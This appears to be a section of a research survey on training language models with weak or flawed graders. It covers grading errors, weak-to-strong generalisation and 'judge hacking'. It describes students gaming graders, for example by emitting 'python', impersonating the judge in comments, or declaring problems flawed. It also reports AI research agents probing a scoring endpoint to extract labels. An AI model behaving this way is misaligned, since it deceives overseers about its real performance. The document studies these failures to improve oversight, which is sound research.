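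### Errors the student can find and repeat

The worst results come from grading errors that a model can exploit on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using a grading program that had the correct answers. They then added one flaw at a time to the program, such as accepting any response that contained a particular word. The table shows each model's accuracy after training.

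| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Accuracy before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

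Both random flaws give a *J* of 0.5. OLMo3-7B did worse with the false negatives, as the equation would predict for a student that gets most answers right during part of its training. Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse with the false positives, so the evidence for the reversal is mixed.

The "python" result contradicts the rule about the sign of *J*. This grader accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is always 1 and its *J* can't fall below zero, yet training with it destroyed the student's ability to do the task. The simple version of the model fails because it treats all wrong answers alike. At the start, ordinary working earned a reward about 20% of the time, while a response containing "python" earned one every time. Training therefore favoured "python", and the student learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output.

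A response containing "Certainly" earns the same guaranteed reward, but the student can still do the sum properly after writing the word. Once nearly every response contains it and so earns 1, learning stops, but nothing pushes the student to get worse.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the average advantage a perfect grader would give responses containing a phrase. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. "Reason step by" was fairly common before training and was associated with wrong answers, and rewarding it reduced the final score to 0.02 out of 1. "To the result" was about as common but was associated with correct answers, and the score levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers but was rarer, and the model trained with it learned to solve the problems without using the phrase, scoring 0.89.

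Error rates measured before training don't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tested a flawed grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value. When they changed it to accept only overestimates or only underestimates within that range, its initial FPR fell but the student did worse, probably because the student learned to miss in one direction. A grader that rejected everything in English started with a *J* near zero but only delayed learning, as Qwen3-1.7B began answering in Chinese.

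How much a trick harms training also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the students didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader.

These flaws are artificial, and a real grader could have several at once. For comparison, Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its *J* is about 0.5, which would be more than enough if its errors were random.

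Plesner and colleagues tested this more directly by having models predict whether the student's code would pass each unit test. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the size of the student, the student's score rose from 48.7% to 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the same student reached 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. They did only one run with each judge and didn't identify a particular trick behind the decline. The smaller judge was useful for a while, but the developer would have needed some other check to know when to stop training.

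Using a reliable grader on some steps can help. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect grader on one step in ten mostly rescued the students whose performance had levelled off, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

### Sending the uncertain cases to a stronger check

A developer can use the weak grader's confidence to decide which answers need a stronger check, instead of checking on a fixed schedule. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule with two thresholds. The system accepts an answer if the weak grader's score is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a stronger check, such as a person or a program.

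If the scores are calibrated, so that answers scored *w* are correct with probability *w*, a rule of this kind is the best possible one based on the score alone. Suppose using the stronger check carries a penalty of 1, accepting a wrong answer a penalty of *a*, and rejecting a correct one a penalty of *b*. Without the check, accepting has an expected penalty of *a*(1 − *w*) and rejecting has one of *bw*. The system chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. With *a* = *b* = 5, it accepts answers scored above 0.8, rejects those scored below 0.2, and uses the stronger check for those in between.

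The invented scores for attempts A to D at 17 × 24 were 0.95, 0.12, 0.73 and 0.88. The rule would accept A and D, reject B, and send C to the stronger check, which would catch its wrong answer. One extra check would therefore be enough to make all four rewards right.

To be useful, the weak grader's scores have to be *sharp* as well as calibrated, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. If half of all answers are correct, a grader that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the rule would send every answer to the stronger check.

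To set the thresholds this way, the developer has to know in advance that the scores are calibrated and what share of answers is correct. Kiyani and colleagues also give an online version that requires neither. The developer chooses acceptable rates for the two kinds of error, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds after each result from the stronger check. For instance, if a wrong answer scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold. It must also send a random sample of confident cases to the stronger check, because otherwise the weak grader's confident mistakes would go undetected.

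They prove that the error rates then stay near the chosen limits, whatever the student or the weak grader does. If both limits are 15%, the combined grader has a *J* of roughly 0.7 or more. However, the guarantee can be loose. With 10,000 wrong answers, random checks on 10% of confident cases and typical settings, it allows an FPR about 10 percentage points above the limit. In the experiments, the measured rates settled close to their limits.

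On small sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong checker solved 44.2% and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The adaptive rule solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, while the weak grader alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak grader's scores were less decisive.

These experiments used a fixed model. The guarantee also holds for a student that changes during training, but only on average over all answers. The weak grader is confident about the remaining false positives, so they are more likely than random errors to share a pattern. A student could gain reward by using such a pattern until the random checks moved the threshold.

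### Learning only from rejections

A developer with no stronger check can still ignore the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Many checks are *one-sided*. For example, a program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOPO, a method that trains the student only on rejected answers. It makes those answers less probable and never directly rewards an accepted one.

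It limits this suppression in two ways. The loss for a rejected answer is

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ)),

where Δ is the answer's log-probability under the student minus its log-probability under a frozen reference model. The pressure on an answer fades once the student has made it much less likely than the reference does. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the grader accepted. If it accepted three answers out of eight, each of the five rejected ones gets a weight of 3/8. If it rejected all eight, the weight is zero, because pushing down every attempt gives no indication of what the student should do instead.

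Accepted answers earn no reward, so a trick like "python" would not get the direct boost it gets from GRPO. It could still spread, because training shifts probability from rejected answers to other answers, and these can include wrong answers that the grader never rejects.

When the grader was a few public unit tests or simple logic checks, NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points on the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. For most of these results, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, although they didn't use the full tests in training. Training Qwen3-4B with NOPO on one set of programming problems also raised its average score on three other sets from 23.7% to 29.5%, while its average after training with GRPO was 23.3%.

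When the student got only one attempt at each of the programming problems used for training, however, NOPO raised its success rate only from 25.0% to 26.9%, compared with 37.2% for GRPO. So NOPO mainly widened the range of problems the student could sometimes solve, without making the student much more reliable.

NOPO also helped least when the grader was a language model. On olympiad problems, each student's own base model graded the solutions, rejecting only those in which it found a concrete error. Over 95% of its rejections were right, but it caught only 9–13% of wrong answers. These figures imply a TPR above 99% and an FPR of around 90%, so *J* was about 0.1. NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller student and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

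A developer can use NOPO without knowing the FPR, but has to know that rejections are nearly always right. A unit test can guarantee this, but a model grader has to be checked against labelled answers, and the result depends on how often the student is wrong. Suppose a grader catches half of all wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the student is wrong half the time, 91% of the rejections are right. If the student is wrong only 10% of the time, that falls to 53%, even though the grader's TPR and FPR haven't changed. The developer would have to repeat the check as the student improves, or the method will suppress almost as many good answers as bad ones.

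## How a student can end up better than its supervisor

A strong model (the *student*) trained on a weaker model's labels often makes fewer mistakes than the labels contain, even though copying the labels exactly would mean copying their mistakes. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. In most experiments on it, the weaker model (the *supervisor*) labels a fixed set of examples once, and the student learns to reproduce those labels without using rewards.

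### Measuring the improvement

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then

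PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70%, and ends at 75%. If training on correct labels would have taken it to 80%, its PGR is (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5. The formula leaves out the student's starting accuracy, so PGR alone doesn't measure how much the student learned from the supervisor's labels.

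PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and got a PGR of about 10, because a student trained on correct labels would have beaten the supervisor by less than 0.1 points.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added an extra training term. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this term strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. Results were notably poor on reward modelling, the task most like grading, in which the student learns to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

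They also warned that their set-up might make the problem look easier than it will be. The students had seen human-level work on these tasks during pretraining, so training could bring out an ability they already had. The students may also have been bad at imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model could be very good at imitating a human supervisor's.

### Why it might happen

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can outperform its supervisor because it already has the ability, and the labels only bring it out. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. If this is right, a few rough labels should be enough for a skill the student picked up in pretraining, but no number of them will help with a skill it lacks.

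Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a small two-layer network that learns a reward. The inputs have *d* dimensions, but pretraining has narrowed the student's search for the feature it needs to a smaller space of *s* dimensions. Using the supervisor's labels, the student finds the feature in a number of steps that grows as *s*^(3/2), regardless of *d*. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that's about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that had to search all *d* dimensions would need at least about 10,000 examples.

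However, the theorem doesn't show that the student can beat its supervisor, because it guarantees only that the student's error will fall to the supervisor's level. It does explain how weak labels can bring out an ability efficiently and, under further conditions, without damaging the student's other abilities.

Another explanation is that the supervisor's errors are too irregular to learn. If the supervisor mislabels examples for no consistent reason, the student can't predict the mistakes and learns the pattern in the correct labels. The improvement should then shrink if training continues until the student has memorised the labels, and Burns and colleagues did need to stop training early to avoid this. The improvement should also disappear when the errors follow a rule. For example, if the supervisor always prefers the longer answer, a stronger student may learn that rule better.

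The two models may also make different mistakes. In the example above, the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student on 60. If the student's 60 are all among the supervisor's 70, combining their answers can't get more than 70 right. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88 questions, so a student that kept its own answers mainly where they were right, and used the supervisor's elsewhere, could do much better than 75. If this explanation is correct, the student should improve less when the two models are alike.

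*Great Models Think Alike* tests that prediction with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) cites the result as evidence that the improvement depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the models complement each other.

### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai work out exactly when a supervisor's errors reach a simple kind of student. Suppose the student can fit only straight lines. If the supervisor's labels wobble around the right line, the best fit is still the right line, but if the labels are tilted, the student learns the full tilt. More generally, the student's squared error is what it would have been with correct labels, plus the contribution from the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

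In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The split below, chosen for illustration, gives those figures.

| Supervisor's error | Part the student can't represent | Part the student inherits | Student's error with correct labels | Student's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

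In the second row the student ends up worse than its supervisor. A developer who compared only the supervisors' accuracy would see no difference between the rows.

A developer can't determine from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, whether a student is better than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors' answers and trained students. In one world, a particular student is better than its supervisor by 3, and in the other the same student is worse by 1. The developer needs some correct labels to tell the worlds apart, but may not need many. When the developer is choosing how to weight several supervisors, the expected loss from choosing badly grows at most with the number of supervisors minus one, and shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels.

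This fits the earlier experiments in which more accurate judges didn't train better students, but it can't directly explain them. The theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. A large language model can also represent almost any pattern of errors, so most of the filtering would have to come from stopping training early or limiting how much the model can change.

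### What the automated researchers found

For a long time the best methods recovered only part of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

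Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days of running experiments and sharing their findings, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses no labels to search the student's activations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. It then uses the supervisor's labels, first to determine which end of the direction means "better" and then as targets in a short round of training.

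Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the supervisor's TPR and FPR separately for different kinds of example and combines its verdict with the student's own estimate. Suppose the student gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct and the supervisor rejects it. If the supervisor's TPR on such answers is 0.6 and its FPR is 0.3, Bayes' rule gives 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7), or 57%, so the answer is still judged more likely correct than not. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the probability drops to 21% and the answer is judged probably wrong.

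The 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected.

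The researchers got more informative results when they applied two of the methods to new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. That's what we'd expect if weak labels mostly bring out ability the student already has.

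A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved its score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the way they asked the model for its own preferences, which gave a signal too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. So the best method may still be untested at that scale.

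The agents trained students without correct labels but needed correct labels to calculate PGR and choose between methods. A developer with no correct labels couldn't run the same search.

### What the student needs before reinforcement learning

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models on very few problems, with wrong reference answers, or with no reference answers. None of the rewards came from a weaker model, but the results show which students can learn from a poor signal.

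Trained on only eight mathematics problems, a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics kept increasing its reward for about 300 updates and gained 29.7 points on the MATH-500 benchmark. A 3B Llama model reached its maximum reward after 55 updates, having largely memorised the answers, and gained 10.8 points.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced some reference answers with the student's most common wrong answers to the same questions. The Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reference answers wrong, while Llama got worse once 50% were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones, so a rising reward was not evidence that the model was learning anything useful.

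Removing the reference answers was much riskier. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answer eventually caused performance to collapse in every setting. Rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's attempts worked only for the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A more general 3B Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates as it learned to give the same output every time.

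The Llama students failed even though their answers were more varied than Qwen's. Their reasoning, as judged by a model, supported the answer less often, even when the answer was right. Rahman and colleagues tested whether they could fix this before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of a 3B Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, and another on only the final solutions to the same problems. In reinforcement learning, the copy trained on reasoning improved with few problems and with majority voting, while the other barely improved or got worse. When they first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, the copy fine-tuned on reasoning improved in all three settings.

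The two copies didn't get equal amounts of training, since the worked reasoning contained about four times as many tokens. The repair also used strong supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning that reached a correct answer. So a student may need strong supervision before it can benefit from weak supervision.

These results also make experiments with weak graders harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. If a student improves with a weak grader, the developer should check that it doesn't improve as much with random marks.

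### A weak model that only comments

A weak model might be able to suggest what to check even if it can't judge the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak one comment on the answer, and the strong one revise it. Qwen3-8B alone solved 71.7% of 60 competition problems. With comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% by itself, it solved 75.0%, or two more problems. The improvement was much larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where comments from a 3.8B model raised a 14B model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

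The comments may not explain all of this improvement. Jin and colleagues also reused comments that had led the strong model to spoil a correct answer, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per question on IFEval, the strong model followed the instructions at least once on 77.8% of questions without comments, 88.0% with the bad comments and 90.8% with the ordinary ones. Much of the benefit there may come from the model looking at its answer again. The quality of the comments mattered more on difficult science questions, where bad ones removed the whole benefit.

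To train the strong model, Jin and colleagues keep a weak critic's comment only if it's relevant and the revised answer is correct. The model then learns to predict what it would have written with the comment, without being shown it. This raised the 14B model's IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7%. A 4B model's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Filtering the comments requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so training with a weak critic still needs a reference answer or some other check.

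### Using the weak model's change as a direction

An older model that has been through reinforcement learning also contains information about what that training changed. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use this to speed up the training of a larger student. Their method, OPRD, needs two frozen copies of the older model, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. For each token the student writes:

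1. Compute the student's ordinary update **g** from a program's check of the final answer.
2. Subtract the old model's scores for each possible next token before training from its scores after training. Keep only the direction of this difference, **d**, scaled to length 1.
3. Strengthen the part of the update that lies along that direction: **g**′ = **g** + λ(**d** · **g**)**d**.

Park and colleagues use λ = 0.5. If the student's update has a component of 0.4 along the old model's direction and 0.3 at right angles to it, the method increases the first to 0.6 and leaves the second at 0.3. It also strengthens updates that go against the old model, so a first component of −0.4 becomes −0.6. The old model therefore affects how strongly the student learns, while the program's reward determines whether the student moves with the old model or against it. The method phases in this strengthening gradually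 because the student's early updates are less reliable.

The table compares OPRD with two simpler methods. The students had about twice as many parameters as their teachers. Each trained student's score is an average over five points in training, so it reflects how quickly the student learned as well as its final ability.

| | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 |
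| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 |
| Student trained on program's rewards | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 |
| Student trained to imitate the teacher | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 |
| Student trained with OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 |

The imitating student improved quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's performance, while the OPRD student went on to surpass it. Even a teacher that solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped its student reach about 88%. Running the two frozen copies added about 12% to training time.

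OPRD can't help when every attempt earns the same reward, because then there is no update to strengthen. A 1.7B student that rarely produced a valid answer stayed below 20% on the puzzles, while simple imitation raised it to 40.5%.

The old model's direction can also contain habits that have nothing to do with skill. On one puzzle, reinforcement learning had made the old model's responses much shorter, so the direction mostly pushed toward shorter answers. The student shortened its answers and got stuck at 52.5%, below the score from ordinary reinforcement learning. When Park and colleagues took the "before" copy later, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. They prove that strengthening the update never reduces a useful update to zero or creates one from nothing, but this evidently doesn't prevent a bad direction from misdirecting a whole training run.

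All these experiments used reliable rewards. If the older model also supplied the verdicts, its mistakes could affect both **g** and **d**, and OPRD might strengthen the errors that the developer wants the student to outgrow. Park and colleagues didn't test this.

### Fixed labels and a live grader

A student trained on fixed labels can copy the supervisor's mistakes but can't cause new ones. If the supervisor wrongly approves 1% of the answers in a training set, that share stays at 1% however long training lasts. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the supervisor grades, so the share can grow as the student learns to produce wrong answers that get approved (judge hacking).

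This weakens the explanation based on irregular errors. A student trained on fixed labels doesn't learn mistakes it can't predict, but a student in reinforcement learning only has to find one by chance and repeat it. The explanation based on different errors also needs an extra step, a way for the student's own prediction to override a doubtful label. The automated researchers' methods include this step, but GRPO uses the reward as given.

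The idea that training brings out existing ability applies best to reinforcement learning, because Rahman and colleagues tested it there. OPRD and the weak completion policies that helped stronger Gemma students also apply, but only where a program can check the answer.

The fixed-label results may be most useful for building a better grader. A developer could train a copy of the new model once on the old model's verdicts, freeze it, and use it to grade the student. The automated researchers' three tasks were all grading tasks of this kind. The risk is that the student's answers will drift from the ones the grader learned from.

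Le and colleagues measured something similar by training reward models on a weak model's preferences from one dataset and testing them on that dataset and others. With ordinary training, the students were on average 1.0 point less accurate on the same dataset than models trained on correct labels. On other datasets, the students were 6.4 points below the ceiling, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels, so better labels alone wouldn't recover most of the loss.

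The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student if its internal activations move too far from those of the original pretrained model. It reduced the part of the loss caused by weak labels to 0.2 points, but the total loss was still 5.5 points. The reward models also gave good results when used to pick the best of four responses, but no student was trained against them, which would be a much harder test.

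## When the student learns to fool the grader

In judge hacking, the student learns to raise the score the grader gives it without becoming more correct. The student can't exploit random grading errors this way because it can't learn to trigger them.

A student that has learned to fool a grader can usually fool it on new problems too. Its score on those problems keeps rising while its accuracy stays flat or falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a student memorises its training problems and does worse on new ones.

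The ability to fool a grader may carry over to new problems better than mathematical skill does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition-style mathematics, using either a judge's verdicts or reference answers as the reward. The student trained on reference answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller for the student trained with a judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. Testing the student on new problems therefore won't reveal that it has learned to fool the judge if the same judge marks the answers.

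### Higher scores without better answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics, using Qwen3-4B as both student and grader. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the grader accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured against reference answers not used in training, stayed at about 0.20.

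The grader's verdicts caused this inflation. When Zhou rewarded the student for matching the reference answer and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the difference between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. Under the grader's rewards, the student made about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes became more convincing. The new wrong answers contained arithmetic errors but were tidy and, on average, shorter than the old ones.

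Accuracy was low because Zhou had the student answer in a compact format without extended reasoning, to leave a lot of room for wrong answers. With normal reasoning, the student started at 84% accuracy, and its pass rate ended only 9 percentage points above its accuracy.

Zhou then had a panel of three other models, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, grade the same student's answers from before and after one round of training. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models did.

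| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | *J* before | *J* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

So the student had found more than a quirk of Qwen3-4B. At best, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and its average over three training runs was 65%. But the evidence from Llama is weaker than its fall in *J* suggests, because more than half of the fall came from Llama rejecting more correct answers. Its true-positive rate, calculated as *J* plus the false-positive rate, was 0.75 before training and 0.65 after.

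Rewarding the student only when the whole panel accepted its answer raised the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, but this training rewards the student for wrong answers that every member accepts.

Judge hacking doesn't always occur, at least in short runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both student and grader, the hacking appeared in three of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

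### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

If the student's accuracy is *a*, the grader's pass rate is

*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Subtracting *a* gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

(1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR).

The first term counts wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the grader accepts everything, so it can't exceed 1 − *a*. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy was 0.20, so the limit was 0.80. The measured gap was 0.74. A student that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.05.

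This limit holds because a pass rate can't exceed 1. It restricts how misleading the pass rate can be, but doesn't predict whether hacking will happen. Zhou also uses it as a forecast, based on the student's accuracy before training. A student that starts out accurate is then safe only if training doesn't make it worse, which isn't always true. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports a student whose accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its grader came to accept practically everything. The forecast would have capped the gap between pass rate and accuracy at 0.67, but it reached about 0.98.

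### The capability gap or the grader's quality

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the grader is weaker than the student. If the
 capability gap matters most, a grader that works today will fail once the student has moved far enough ahead. If the grader's quality matters more, a developer can keep using a good grader for much longer. The two effects are hard to separate because switching to a weaker grader usually both lowers the grader's quality and widens the gap.

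Wang tried to separate them by training students of two sizes against several frozen judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a set of grade-school problems. The judges gave soft Yes/No scores without reasoning first. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The table shows the results for the smaller student.

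| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Late in training | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

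Within each family, larger judges resisted hacking better, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Across all 12 pairings of student and judge, hacking was negatively correlated with AUC (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between hacking and the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. In one, a 3B judge graded the smaller student and a 7B judge graded the larger one. The 3B judge had the bigger lead over its student, so if the gap were decisive, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, it lost half of its ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. The other comparison also suggested that the gap was not decisive.

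None of the 12 pairings raised the student's average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward to check whether the judges' grading had limited the gains. The larger student gained 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so the training may have been too short to help it, whatever the reward.

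The accuracy of the students' sampled answers during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could easily mistake for progress. In the pairing of the larger student with the 3B judge, training mostly made the student more consistent. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 23 points when answers were sampled, but by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points when it gave its single most probable answer.

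Wang's results favour the grader's quality as the explanation, but they don't settle the question. With 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations isn't statistically clear. The two explanations also overlap, because a judge's AUC depends on whose answers it grades. All four judges that Wang tested with both students had a lower AUC on the larger student's answers. A stronger student can therefore cause problems by lowering the grader's quality, which is consistent with concerns about the gap.

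Wang's design barely tests a weak judge with a strong student, the situation that matters most for grading with older models. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its student. It was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the student's 61%, and it came from a different model family. The student had also fooled the comparison judge almost completely, which left little room for a worse result. Wang found no sign of a gap effect in this case, but the test was very unlikely to detect one.

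### A weaker judge with a stronger student

Kenton and colleagues studied this situation. Their judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and their student was a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The student's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation.

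The weaker judge helped at first. The student's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a student trained on reference answers. The performance gap recovered was therefore (72.6 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7), or 0.56. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with Plesner and colleagues' smaller judge.

The tricks were much cruder than the tidy wrong answers in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. The student added comments impersonating the judge, and the rate of this behaviour reached about 90% before training was a third complete. It also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

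Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The student learned to fool it faster, but this fits both explanations, since the change made the judge worse and also widened the gap between judge and student. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the same weak grader and varied the size of the student. Students of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions. Early in training, about 39% of the criteria that the grader newly credited did not deserve credit, according to a panel of stronger models, and that share rose by about 25 points for every size of student. This is further evidence that the grader's own ability matters more than the gap, at least over that range of student sizes.

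The useful measurement for a developer is the grader's TPR and FPR on the current student's answers, which capture both effects. A good result won't last indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong enough optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed grader, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

### Making the grader answer first

A grader that reads a finished answer tends to accept it. Zhou told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing, and to accept the student's answer only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the student's answer throughout.

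Under this rule, the grader accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the student. If it works independently, its FPR can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its limit was 7%. The FPR of 71.9% under the earlier instruction was far above this limit, which shows that the student's answer was influencing what was supposed to be the grader's own solution.

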